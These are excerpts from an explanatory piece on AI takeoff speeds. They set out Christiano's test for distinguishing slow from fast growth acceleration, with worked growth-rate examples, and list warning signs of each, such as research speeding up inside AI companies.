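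The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and so on. Output more than doubles over the four years in which growth rises from 6% to 48%, before it first doubles within a single year, so change counts as slow. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output doubles in the last of these years after rising by only about 76% over the previous four, so change counts as fast.

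An early sign of slow change would be productivity growth well above its usual range in many industries while people still did much of AI research. Growth in world output of around 9% a year would be a stronger sign. Output doubles in eight years at that rate, and Christiano expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one if change was slow.

The warning signs of fast change would appear mostly inside AI companies. Their research would speed up several-fold while productivity elsewhere kept growing at its usual rate. Their internal models would pull further ahead of the ones they sold, and they might move chips from serving customers to research. Late 2026 looks more like the start of fast change than of slow change, since AI has sped up research at Anthropic while its measured contribution to the wider economy is still small.

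The same pattern would appear if the software loop faded or if adoption took decades, and world output might then never double within four years, let alone within one. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to track whether AI progress keeps speeding up inside AI companies, and whether newer models need less time and help to become useful in ordinary businesses.
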